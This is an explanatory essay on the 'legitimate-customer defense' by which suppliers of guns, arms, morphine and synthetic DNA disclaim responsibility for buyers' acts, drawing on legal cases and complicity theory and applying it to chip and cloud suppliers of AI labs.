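# The legitimate-customer defense for suppliers of dangerous goods

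## What the defense claims

The legitimate-customer defense is the claim that a seller who supplies only lawful, licensed, reputable buyers bears no responsibility for what those buyers do with the goods. Gun shops, arms manufacturers, drug wholesalers and makers of surveillance equipment have all relied on some version of it. The defense now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need enormous amounts of computing power and get much of it from other firms. Nvidia designs chips, and companies like Amazon and Microsoft run data centers that use them. If the models do serious harm, these suppliers can answer that they sold to well-known, law-abiding customers. The strength of that answer would depend partly on how strong the defense is in general.

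A gun shop's account of its sales illustrates the defense. In October 2017 Stephen Paddock fired on a concert in Las Vegas, killing dozens of people and injuring more than 500. Over the previous year he had bought guns from Guns & Guitars, a shop in Mesquite, Nevada. "We follow every letter of the law," its general manager, Christopher Sullivan, told Mesquite Local News, adding that everything had "checked out each time". Sullivan said that five guns in a year was very few compared with what collectors buy, and that sales were soaring anyway because people expected Hillary Clinton to restrict guns if elected. In a formal statement carried by NBC Bay Area, he said that the shop had followed every background check and procedure the law required, and that Paddock had never seemed "unstable or unfit". The Las Vegas Review-Journal later reported, in *Utah man had no idea he bought gun*, that the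 shop had sold Paddock a pistol and four rifles over ten months, and that he had acquired all of his guns legally.

Suppose every word of Sullivan's account is true. The defense then runs like this:

1. The buyer is lawful and reputable.
2. The seller followed the rules that govern the sale.
3. What the buyer does next is the buyer's own act.
4. So the seller has no further responsibility for it.

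Records can settle most of premises 1 and 2, though "reputable" means more than "lawful". The background check showed that Paddock could legally buy a gun, but Sullivan could say of his reputation only that nothing had seemed wrong. Premise 3 is harder to deny, but it proves less than it seems to. Others can share responsibility for what the buyer does, as a getaway driver shares responsibility for a bank robbery. The argument needs a further premise to get from 3 to 4, and most of the dispute about the defense is over what that premise could be.

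The argument also shifts from buyer status to end use. Premises 1 and 2 concern whether the buyer is registered, licensed, recognized, or reputable, while the conclusion concerns what someone finally does with the goods.

### How much good standing is supposed to prove

People who invoke the defense rarely say how strong they mean it to be. In the conclusive version, the buyer's good standing clears the seller, whatever other evidence emerges. In the presumptive version, good standing clears the seller unless a critic produces contrary evidence, such as an order far too large for the buyer's needs or a warning that the seller ignored. In the mitigating version, a seller who checked the buyer still bears some responsibility but is less to blame than one who did not.

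Sullivan was probably arguing for the presumptive version. Under the conclusive version, the checks Paddock passed would have been enough, whether or not he had seemed unstable or bought an unusual number of guns. Sullivan brought up both points, which makes sense only if signs of instability or unusual purchases would have counted against the shop.

American product-liability law has had to choose among similar options. The question there is whether a manufacturer that met the safety regulations can still be liable for a defective product, which bears more on premise 2 than on premise 1. Courts have occasionally treated compliance as conclusive. Law Journal Newsletters (2017) describes such outcomes as rare and cites a 2006 Idaho case in which compliance with a federal rule on flammable clothing barred the claim. Statutes in Colorado and Utah presume that a compliant product is not defective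 until someone proves otherwise. Wisconsin has a similar presumption but limits it to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, so it does not apply to negligence claims. The traditional rule gives compliance less weight than any of these. According to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*, a jury may hear that the manufacturer complied and may give that some weight, but compliance does not decide the case. In late 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declared evidence of compliance inadmissible in product-liability cases, which is a minority view.

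The American Legislative Exchange Council, an advocacy group that drafts model bills for US states, makes a serious argument for giving compliance more weight than the traditional rule does. Its *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act* says that meeting regulations can be expensive for a business, and that protection from liability gives it a reason to spend the money. The same reasoning would apply to customer checks, since a seller who gets no credit for vetting buyers has less reason to vet them. This supports giving sellers some credit, but it supports a presumption about as well as it supports complete immunity. It also assumes that the regulations are strict enough, whereas American courts have mostly treated safety regulations as a minimum.

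### How a buyer comes to count as legitimate

The meaning of "legitimate" depends on the goods. For a gun buyer, it mainly means having no disqualifying record. Licensed dealers in Texas must run each buyer through a national background-check system, and the Texas Tribune (2019) reported that the only criminal convictions that block a purchase there are felonies and domestic-violence misdemeanors. Because the check covers only a buyer's past, someone with a clean record who is planning violence will pass it.

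In the United States, a morphine manufacturer may ship the drug only to wholesalers, pharmacies, hospitals and doctors registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Registration covers the business, and individual shipments need no separate approval. Arms exporters commonly ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states that it is the final recipient and often promises not to pass the goods on without permission. The certificate does address end use, but only through a promise from the buyer, who has the most reason to make it. The buyer of the largest weapons is usually a state, whose legitimacy depends on recognition by other governments. Governments mostly recognize whoever controls a country, largely regardless of how those in control treat its people.

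All of these checks apply to restricted goods, which a seller may supply only to approved buyers or under special rules. Laboratories that order custom-made DNA face a more thorough check, because the seller can examine the order as well as the customer.

### Synthetic DNA: checking the buyer and the order

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. Most orders are harmless, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin. The risk became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organizations acted first, with screening software that gene-synthesis companies could use voluntarily from the mid-2000s.

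ASPR's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the US health department's preparedness office, describes how to screen orders. The supplier confirms who the customer is and compares the ordered sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, called a "sequence of concern", it must verify the customer's legitimacy. Useful evidence includes the proposed end use, an institutional affiliation, the name of a biosafety officer, publications, grant numbers, business licenses, registration with the federal program for dangerous pathogens, and a signed statement from the purchaser and final recipient. If doubts remain, the supplier should refuse the order and report it to the FBI. After delivery, researchers should pass flagged material only to people with a legitimate use for it and should record the transfer. ASPR's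 companion guide recommends that they also check the recipient much as the original supplier checked them.

A good reputation does not exempt a customer from questions here. A respected virologist who orders part of a dangerous virus is asked more questions than a stranger who orders a harmless gene. But the guidance defines verifying legitimacy as authenticating the recipient as "a legitimate member of the scientific community", which is a test of status. The supplier treats the proposed end use as evidence of that status and does not visit the laboratory afterwards to check what happened to the order.

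That guidance was voluntary. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved "Adherent Suppliers". According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA chain), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, so the supplier stays involved after the sale. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

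The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screeners and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, so buyers will check suppliers as well as being checked by them.

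The policy has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the Chinese science reporter 王 (2026) relays further objections from American researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, none of whom would see enough of it to object. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories.

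Two bills before Congress would extend screening to private buyers. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) presents a June 2026 open letter, which the foundation helped organize, that calls for a legal requirement of this kind, so that DNA suppliers would have to check what customers order. Its signers include executives of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out a target that has not yet been met. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

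### Three ways a sale can lead to harm

Diversion happens when goods pass from an approved buyer to someone nobody approved. For example, an adult shows valid identification, buys beer and hands it to a fifteen-year-old in the parking lot.

Misuse happens when the approved buyer uses the goods wrongfully. For example, a company rents a car to a licensed driver, who gets drunk and drives it into a bus stop. The Las Vegas shooting was also misuse, since Paddock passed the checks and then did the killing himself.

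Harm from ordinary use occurs when a buyer uses the goods for the purpose they openly bought them for. For example, when an adult buys cigarettes and smokes them at home, the smoke damages the lungs of everyone in the apartment, even though no one lied to the shop or broke a rule.

The strength of the defense depends on whether the harm comes from diversion, misuse or ordinary use, which people can easily miss when they argue about "bad actors". Better customer checks can reduce diversion and misuse, because some buyers are more likely than others to resell beer or drive drunk. They do almost nothing about harm from ordinary use, since a reputable customer's cigarettes produce the same smoke as anyone else's. Premise 3 is also weaker for ordinary use. Smoking is still the smoker's own act, but the shop sold the cigarettes for that purpose and can hardly claim it didn't expect the customer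 to smoke them.

### What "responsible" means

A seller is causally responsible if the sale helped bring about the harm, whether or not the seller was at fault. Sportsman's Warehouse sold Paddock ten guns at its store in St. George, Utah, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that seven of them ended up in the hotel suite. Those sales helped arm Paddock, whether or not anyone at the store could have known what he was planning.

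A seller is legally responsible if a court or regulator can punish it or make it pay under the rules of a given place and time, and morally responsible if it deserves blame. Both kinds of responsibility often depend on complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong, and both often distinguish knowledge from purpose. A shopkeeper who sells a gun for the money, knowing that the customer plans a murder, has knowledge but not purpose. A shopkeeper who also wants the victim dead has both. Some laws apply only to the second shopkeeper, though few people would call the first one innocent.

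Legal and moral responsibility can differ. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should act with due diligence, which means continually working to find, prevent and answer for harms linked to their business. The same document states that it creates no new obligations in international law. A company can therefore fall well short of the principles without breaking any law.

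A seller can have a duty to prevent future harm without being to blame for anything in the past. That duty depends on what the seller knows now and how much leverage it has, meaning its power to change what a buyer does through contract terms, pressure or a refusal to supply. Sullivan told police about cleaning several AR-15-style rifles for Paddock from August 2017 on, and about hearing from Paddock that each had fired about 1,000 rounds. That may well be unremarkable for a keen shooter, and it does not mean Sullivan should have guessed anything. But it shows that the seller was still dealing with Paddock and the guns weeks before the attack, when a more worrying remark would have called for some response. The defense's conclusion that the seller has "no further responsibility" covers both blame and future duty, though someone could accept it for blame and reject it for future duty.

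### Three excuses that sound similar

Sellers often combine the defense with other arguments. A quick way to separate them is to replace the respectable buyer with a disreputable one and see which arguments still apply.

Unlike three other defenses of a sale, the legitimate-customer defense fails if the customer turns out to be a criminal. "Someone else would sell it" means that refusing would change nothing, and a seller could say the same about a sale to a gangster. It is sometimes true. Texas's governor said that the gunman who killed seven people around Odessa in 2019 had failed a background check, and he got a rifle anyway. "The government approved it" moves the judgment from the seller to the state, and governments sometimes approve sales to buyers with dreadful records. The UN principles count against that move because they treat the state's duty to protect people as separate from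 the company's responsibility to respect their rights. "The product is neutral" is a claim about the goods, so if it is true, it is true whoever buys them.

### The compute supply chain

In AI, the goods usually pass through several companies. Chip designers, most prominently Nvidia, design the specialized processors that train and run AI models, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, install thousands of these chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. A lab uses that computing power to train a model and then to run it for its users, who include schoolchildren and armies. Some companies fill more than one of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and owns Google DeepMind, and some labs build their own data centers. Each supplier can invoke the defense about its own customer,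 as Nvidia can about a cloud provider and a cloud provider can about a lab, though suppliers differ in how much of the customer's activity they can observe. All three routes to harm exist in AI. A buyer can divert chips by smuggling them to a company barred from having them. A lab can misuse computing power by breaking the law with it. A lab can also create danger by doing exactly what it told its suppliers it would do, which is to build a more capable model than anyone has built before.

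## The moral argument for relying on the buyer, and the objections

Guns & Guitars could fairly say that the killings in Las Vegas were Paddock's own acts. But to claim that it has no responsibility at all, the shop needs a reason why a buyer's act should clear the seller who equipped him. Four reasons come up most often. The buyer's free choice may end the seller's responsibility for what follows. Preventing harm may be the job of regulators and buyers, so sellers can rely on them. Sellers may know too little about end use to answer for it. And it may be wrong for private companies to judge customers who have broken no law. All four are good reasons in some cases, but none covers every sale to a reputable buyer.

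### The buyer's free choice

The idea that a free choice breaks the chain of responsibility owes most to *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They noticed that when people name the cause of an event such as a house fire, they pass over ordinary conditions like the oxygen in the air. They look for something abnormal, like a can of gasoline in the hallway, or for a deliberate human act, and once they find one they usually look no further back.

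*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article about causation in the English criminal courts, quotes the rule that Hart and Honoré drew from this. The "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, if the second person means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting in concert. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on the rule in the case of a man named Kennedy, who had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The court held that Kennedy had not caused the injection, because an informed adult of sound mind had chosen it. If that is right, a shop that sells a rifle to an adult with a clean record seems to have a good case too, though the man in Kennedy's case harmed himself, while Paddock harmed other people without their consent.

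Honoré gave a further reason for the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A student who passes an exam has usually had help from parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the fees. If everyone who made the success possible were equally responsible for it, it would be no more the student's achievement than theirs. People need some outcomes to count as their own, crimes as well as exam results. Experiments in psychology also suggest that the rule matches how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes from them that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice, are empirically well founded. So a seller who points to the buyer's choice appeals to something most people already believe.

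Even if the buyer's choice breaks the causal chain, the seller could still be responsible, because causing harm is only one way to become responsible for it. Honoré himself notes that the law often holds people responsible for helping others to do harm, or for giving them the opportunity. Employers are also responsible for injuries that their employees cause, even if the employers did nothing to cause them.

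It is also unclear why finding a second cause should remove the first. John Gardner, another Oxford legal philosopher, discusses this in a later essay that is also called *Causation in the Law*. If a bridge collapses under an ambulance carrying a stabbing victim, and the victim drowns, the collapse explains the drowning, but the stabbing still put the victim in the ambulance. Gardner suggests that courts sometimes settle such cases by deciding which risks each person should bear, and that people bear more risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give others an opportunity to do. This favors sellers, since a gun shop gives its customers the means to kill but no reason to. But it only shows that the seller bears less of the risk than someone who hires a killer.

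The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Hart and Honoré had chosen the wrong test. In his view, the more expectable the second person's act was, the less it breaks the chain of causation, even if it was entirely voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends this view and counts an act as expectable if people commonly do it or if the first person had special reason to expect it from this particular individual.

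One of its examples is the English case of *Field*. Field convinced a man of his affection, knew that the man had named him in his will, and secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind. One evening Field encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, which killed him in combination with a sedative. The victim knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it, but the jury still convicted Field, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. This makes sense if Field had spent months making that choice likely, but it is hard to explain if an informed choice always breaks the chain of causation. In a milder case that Gardner describes, from the law of negligence, a government department took young offenders on a trip to the seaside, where they vandalized some yachts. The department was responsible because the vandalism was rather predictable. However, the department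 had custody of the offenders, and a shop has no such control over its customers.

Under Feinberg's test, the buyer's standing matters. A hospital is much less likely than a stranger to misuse morphine, so misuse by a hospital is more surprising and the supplier has a better excuse. That excuse weakens as the supplier learns more. If a hospital suddenly orders fifty times its usual amount, misuse is no longer surprising, whatever the hospital's reputation.

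Even on Hart and Honoré's own account, the free-choice argument covers less than sellers tend to claim. It concerns abnormal events and people who intend the harm, such as a murderer with a rifle. It doesn't cover a parent whose smoking at home damages a child's lungs, because the parent doesn't intend the damage and smoking at home is normal. The argument therefore helps sellers most when the harm comes from misuse, and very little when it comes from ordinary use.

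### Leaving prevention to regulators and buyers

Sellers can argue that they are part of what philosophers call a division of moral labor, which often protects people better than having everybody check everything. In medicine, for example, the doctor judges what the patient needs, the pharmacist checks the dose without repeating the doctor's examination, and the patient takes the pills as directed. Similarly, regulators who license buyers have inspectors, police records and intelligence reports that no shop could match. A seller who investigates a licensed buyer again is likely to waste money and make more mistakes.

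Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, offers a basis for this. He leans towards the view that avoiding wrongdoing by anyone is everyone's concern, while some philosophers think each person should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. But he argues that people should usually concentrate on their own conduct, because they are best placed to control it. The wrongdoer, his mother, his teacher or the law may be better placed to stop his wrong.

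But Gardner also distinguishes between stepping in to prevent a wrong and refusing to enable it. Stepping in usually demands more and achieves less. A gun shop can't follow its customers home, and nobody thinks it should, but it can refuse to sell a tenth rifle to someone who frightens the staff and lose only one sale. So the division of labor excuses a seller for not preventing most harm, but it is a weaker excuse when the harm is done with the seller's own goods.

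Relying on others also makes sense only while they are doing their part. A pharmacist can normally trust a doctor's prescriptions, but deferring to the doctor no longer justifies filling them once the doctor has sent in two hundred for the same opioid in a week. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the US Supreme Court took a similar view of a drug company's sales to a registered doctor.

Sometimes the division of labor assigns the checking to the seller, as American policy on synthetic DNA does. A seller in that position can't leave the checking to the regulator, because the regulator is relying on the seller.

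In the arms trade, the appeal to regulators is especially strong, since governments decide when to fight and what to fight with. Byrne, in *Assessing Arms Makers' Corporate Social Responsibility* (2007), traces this to old assumptions about national sovereignty, which treat arms makers as tools of the state and so clear them of responsibility for what people do with their products. Byrne replies that many of these companies are politically powerful in their own right, and that the weapons business stays profitable because of government priorities that the industry fosters and largely controls. Byrne also reports that people from the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, held all three US appointments at a 2006 UN conference on small arms. The conference ended without a treaty, although many countries were ready to sign one.

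Companies that help write the rules can't treat them as somebody else's independent judgment. Byrne's point is a good objection to a large contractor with a staff of lobbyists, but it doesn't apply to a small firm that makes aircraft bolts and has no contact with legislators.

### What a seller can know

Many sellers never learn what happens to their goods. A wholesaler that ships a centrifuge to a university may hear nothing more until someone needs a spare part. Buyers have trade secrets and private lives, and demanding a full account of every use would be too intrusive. It seems unfair to blame sellers for outcomes they had no reasonable way to foresee.

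That is right as far as it goes, but sellers can also avoid finding out. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), the political philosopher James Christensen imagines an official who approves a weapons sale to an oppressive government without looking at the evidence. The sale turns out to make no difference to anyone, as the official could have predicted from the evidence. Christensen thinks the official still seems to act wrongly. People buy a pizza or a novel mostly for its effects on themselves, but they buy weapons to be able to affect other people. An official about to arm an oppressive government should therefore presume that the sale will badly hurt innocent people until the evidence suggests otherwise.

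This presumption would be much too harsh for a shop that sells a shotgun to a farmer. Still, the example suggests a sensible general rule that sellers should find out more when their goods are more dangerous to third parties and the buyer has more reason to endanger those people.

Pleading ignorance also fits awkwardly with the rest of the defense. The seller claims to know the buyer well enough to call it reputable, and a good reputation is useful here only as evidence of how the buyer will behave. A seller who relies on it is already predicting end use. The prediction may be right, but the seller can hardly also claim that end use is unknowable.

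A supplier can also know how its customers will behave as a group without knowing what any one of them will do. A car rental company doesn't know which customers will drive drunk this year, but its insurer can estimate how many will. A shop that sells cigarettes can't claim not to know that its customers will smoke them.

### Whether companies should judge lawful customers

Suppose the only bank in a small town closes a fertility clinic's accounts because the bank's directors disapprove of IVF. The clinic is legal and its patients did nothing wrong, but a few directors have blocked something the legislature allows and may have put the clinic out of business. Cases like this make people uneasy about asking companies to act on moral judgments. The public didn't elect the directors, their judgment may be poor, and the customers cannot appeal.

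In an earlier article, *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen argues that governments have a duty to protect their citizens from armed attack and need weapons to do it. Some countries can't make adequate weapons themselves, so someone must be allowed to sell to them. If arms companies refused every government they disapproved of, they could leave innocent people undefended.

Christensen also argues that the same right to security limits the trade. Any government or company that arms a regime that kills its own citizens makes those crimes easier and becomes complicit in them. A company that refuses such a sale is only deciding what it will do itself, not convicting or punishing the customer. It can't avoid that decision, since selling is also a choice.

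Companies also routinely judge lawful conduct when their own interests are at stake. They turn away customers with poor credit and fire employees for being rude. According to Byrne, the arms manufacturer General Dynamics bans weapons on its own premises.

The rest of the objection concerns the seller's reasons for refusing and the seller's power. Refusing customers for their religion or politics is much worse than refusing them for what they are about to do with the goods. Refusal is also more serious when the seller is the only source of something people need. Both concerns apply to the bank in the example, but usually neither applies to a company that declines to sell tear gas to a police force with a record of gassing peaceful crowds.

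### What complicity theories make of the buyer's standing

If none of the four reasons clears every seller, we need to know when a seller shares responsibility for what a buyer does. Philosophers have given different accounts of this, and the buyer's standing matters differently in each.

Christopher Kutz, of the University of California, Berkeley, began with harms that many people do together. No single airman made a difference to the destruction of Dresden in 1945, yet it would be strange to say that none was accountable for it. Kutz's solution is the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). Under this principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do are accountable for what those others do, and each is accountable for what the group does together "independently of the actual difference I make". Taking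 part means acting with a shared goal in mind. For example, if one friend brings wine and another brings cheese, each is doing their part in having a picnic.

Kutz applies this to people who would rather not think of themselves as involved. In one example, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe the company also uses them in land mines. The engineer dislikes this but keeps working there, and Kutz counts that as participation. In another, Miriam, who leans toward pacifism, works in a university lab funded by the US Defense Department, on technology likely to end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

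Most sellers are further removed from the buyer's wrong than Miriam is. They want the money and are indifferent to the customer's plans. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) calls it facilitation when someone aids a wrong without intentionally promoting it. He discusses facilitation in a separate chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, alongside harms such as pollution that arise without any joint project. So the Complicity Principle in its usual form doesn't cover an ordinary sale over the counter, though it does cover a supplier that plans an operation with the buyer or adapts the product to the buyer's particular wrongful purpose.

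A supplier that joins in a wrong is accountable for it whether its partner is a street gang or a ministry of defense, so the buyer's status has no direct weight here. The buyer's good standing may even count against the supplier, since companies tend to form their closest partnerships with large, well-known customers.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too heavily on people's states of mind. People under suspicion describe their own jobs in the most flattering way, and some sincerely believe the description. She would ask instead whether the description is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organization they do the work for. A salesman may believe that he "just ships boxes," but that description is false if his job includes training the customer's officers to use what is in them. Lawson (2013) would instead extend Kutz's principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective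 harm. This would cover many more sellers, and the buyer's standing would then matter as evidence of what the seller knew.

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner argues, against Kutz, that nobody is complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. Principals commit the wrong, and accomplices contribute to it through them. Someone who pays a hitman causes the killing to happen, even though the hitman is the killer and remains fully responsible. This answers the free-choice argument. The buyer's full responsibility does not reduce the seller's, because an accomplice always contributes to what another responsible person does.

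The contribution can be small, or even unnecessary. Someone who lends a burglar tools has contributed to the burglary if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar would have got in without them. Gardner reasons similarly about the arms dealer who says "if I don't do it, somebody else will". The dealer has made his own deals and prevented some of his competitors' deals. He could cite the deals he prevented as a justification only if he had gone into the business to prevent them, which he clearly didn't.

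On Gardner's account, the buyer's legitimacy doesn't change the seller's causal contribution, since a rifle works the same way for a licensed owner as for anyone else. But it can help justify the sale, and Gardner thinks justification has to be considered before someone is judged an accomplice. A seller who checked the buyer and had good grounds to expect harmless use can offer those facts as a justification.

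Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They grade it by how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The contributor's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily and on what they knew. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, their broadest category of complicity covers anyone who knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a harm. People can be complicit without being blameworthy. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, but the threat excuses the teller.

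This is probably the most useful of the three accounts for comparing sellers, because it shows what a buyer's good name can and can't affect. A good name bears mainly on what the seller should have known. A seller has less reason to suspect a registered hospital than an anonymous buyer who pays in cash, so it is harder to say that the seller should have known the goods would be misused. A good name doesn't reduce the seller's contribution, which depends on the goods, or make the wrong less bad. A recognized army that turns on civilians can kill far more people than a gangster with the same weapons, so selling to a respectable buyer can contribute to a much worse wrong.

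### British tear gas in Hong Kong

In September 2014, Hong Kong's police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British company had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. The buyer was a lawful police force with an ordinary reason to own tear gas, and nobody had diverted the gas. Christensen uses the case in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* because Hong Kong was not an obvious pariah like South Africa under apartheid. Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, classed it as partially free, and the Democracy Index classed it as a "flawed democracy".

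Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, used the "someone else would sell it" excuse when he called it "a rather immaterial point" that the Hong Kong police's tear gas was British, since they could have bought it from the United States. In July 2015 the British government issued an open licence that let a British company sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas, CS hand grenades and other crowd-control equipment. In 2019 hundreds of thousands of people protested there against a plan to allow extradition to mainland China, and the authorities fired thousands of rounds of tear gas. Britain said that June it would issue no new licences for crowd-control equipment, but it left existing ones in force. It imposed an embargo in 2020, after China brought in a new security law.

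Police can use tear gas to stop a riot without killing anyone, so the original sale may well have been defensible. The licence of July 2015 is much harder to defend. The buyer was still the same lawful police force, but the evidence about how it used tear gas had changed, and a seller who looked only at the buyer's status would have missed that. Christensen concludes that arms sales call for moral scrutiny whenever the seller can reasonably expect the buyer to use the weapons for internal repression, even if the buyer is far from the worst of regimes. This standard could still allow some sales to Hong Kong's police, but the seller could not justify them by the buyer's respectability alone.

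A shorter essay by Christensen, *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, contrasts exporters who would sell only if the sale was unlikely to make things worse with exporters who would sell regardless. Christensen argues that selling regardless is callous because the decision ignores the interests of the potential victims. Christensen is responding to people who say their sales make no difference, but the argument applies equally to the conclusive version of the legitimate-customer defense, because a company that treats a license as enough to justify a sale would have sold the gas whatever the police had done with the last shipment.

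### Two meanings of "legitimate"

Much of the defense's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the word "legitimate." A legitimate buyer may be one that does nothing wrong with the goods, or one that the law recognizes, such as a registered company, a licensed dealer or a government with a seat at the United Nations.

If "legitimate" means legally recognized, the seller can usually prove with a certificate that the buyer is legitimate. But that alone doesn't justify the sale, because legally recognized buyers sometimes do terrible things. Hong Kong's police, for example, were legally recognized when they used tear gas on protesters.

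If "legitimate" means acting permissibly, the conclusion does follow, at least for complicity, because the buyer has done no wrong for the seller to contribute to. (The seller could still commit a wrong of its own, such as hiding a defect.) But the seller then has to show that the buyer's use of the goods was permissible, which is usually the point in dispute, and no certificate can prove it. In practice, sellers tend to prove that the buyer is legally recognized and then draw the conclusion that would follow only if the buyer had acted permissibly.

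A more modest argument avoids the ambiguity. Lawful and reputable buyers mostly use goods permissibly, so a buyer's standing is evidence of permissible use. This supports the presumptive version of the defense, which is reasonable when the check separates safer buyers from more dangerous ones. How much protection it gives depends on how well the check does this and on whether the danger comes from who buys the goods.

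### A thousand buyers

Suppose 1,000 people want to buy a dangerous tool, and 20 of them would deliberately misuse it. The seller starts checking buyers' records and references, and turns away 15 of the misusers along with 30 people who would have done no harm. That leaves 955 buyers, of whom 5 are misusers, so the rate of misuse falls from 2% to about 0.5%.

Suppose the tool is also hard to use safely, so that every buyer, careful or not, has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident even when following the instructions exactly.

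| | Before the check | After the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers | 1,000 | 955 |
| Misusers | 20 | 5 |
| Rate of misuse | 2% | about 0.5% |
| Risk of accident for each buyer | 1% | 1% |
| Expected accidents | 10 | about 9.6 |

The check prevents three-quarters of the cases of misuse, but it refuses two harmless people for every dangerous one. Most people would accept that for a sufficiently dangerous tool. A seller who could run such a check cheaply but didn't would be seriously at fault. If the seller did run it and one of the 5 dangerous buyers it misses commits a crime, the seller has a real defense, provided that nothing else about that buyer gave cause for alarm.

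The check doesn't reduce the risk of an accident for each customer. The expected number of accidents falls slightly, but only because there are fewer customers, and it returns to 10 if the seller finds another 45 buyers who pass. Accidents made up a third of the expected harmful events before the check and make up about two-thirds after it. As the seller gets better at keeping out bad customers, good customers account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

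A different kind of check might help. A driving test makes roads safer because it measures skill, while a clean criminal record and a letter from an employer would be weak evidence that someone can drive well. The seller could also redesign the tool, limit where people use it or stop selling it. Otherwise, it has to argue that the tool's benefits justify a 1% risk to other people. That may be true, as it is for many useful machines, but the seller would have to show it by comparing the benefits with the risks. A frontier AI lab would have to do the same if the danger lay in the models it openly set out to build.

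## Court rulings on drug suppliers whose buyers were registered

American narcotics law is a good test of the defense because it specifies in advance who counts as a legitimate buyer. Under the Harrison Narcotic Act of 1914, dealers in morphine had to register with the government and could supply the drug only on a written order using an official form. A wholesaler who followed these rules could prove that every customer was lawful. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court considered whether that proof was a sufficient defense.

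### Morphine by mail

The Direct Sales Company of Buffalo, New York, was a registered drug manufacturer and wholesaler that sold by mail, mostly to pharmacists and doctors in small towns. It had no traveling salesmen and instead sent out catalogs about three times a month. According to trial judge Wyche's opinion in *United States v. Direct Sales Co* (1942), each catalog came with a small slip offering morphine tablets at 30% to 40% below other suppliers' prices.

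One customer was John Tate, a registered doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. Tate was supplying addicts and drug dealers. He paid the company less than $2 per hundred tablets and resold them for $4 to $8, and the dealers charged addicts as much as $25.

In August 1936 a federal narcotics agent named Bransky visited the company's offices and told its officers that large quantities of the drugs they sold to registered buyers were reaching the illegal market. He asked for their help. The officers replied that they sold only to registrants, on order forms, and had no way of knowing what happened to the drugs after that.

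Bransky then told them how to identify doctors who were supplying addicts. He said the average doctor bought 200 to 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year (a grain is about 65 milligrams), and that a doctor who ordered half-grain tablets was usually supplying addicts. He also had a list of 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offenses. With the company's permission, he searched its records and found that 55 of those doctors were its customers.

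That is 27% of the convicted doctors, in a country with more than 1,350 wholesalers who could have supplied them. The figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a doctor could buy from several wholesalers, and a national mail-order firm would have more customers than most and so would have had some convicted ones however it behaved. It would be fairer to compare the 27% with the company's share of all doctors, but neither the trial judge nor the Supreme Court gave that share. Even so, the officers could hardly have missed the warning. They had given registration as their reason for trusting customers, and they now knew that dozens of their registered customers had been criminals.

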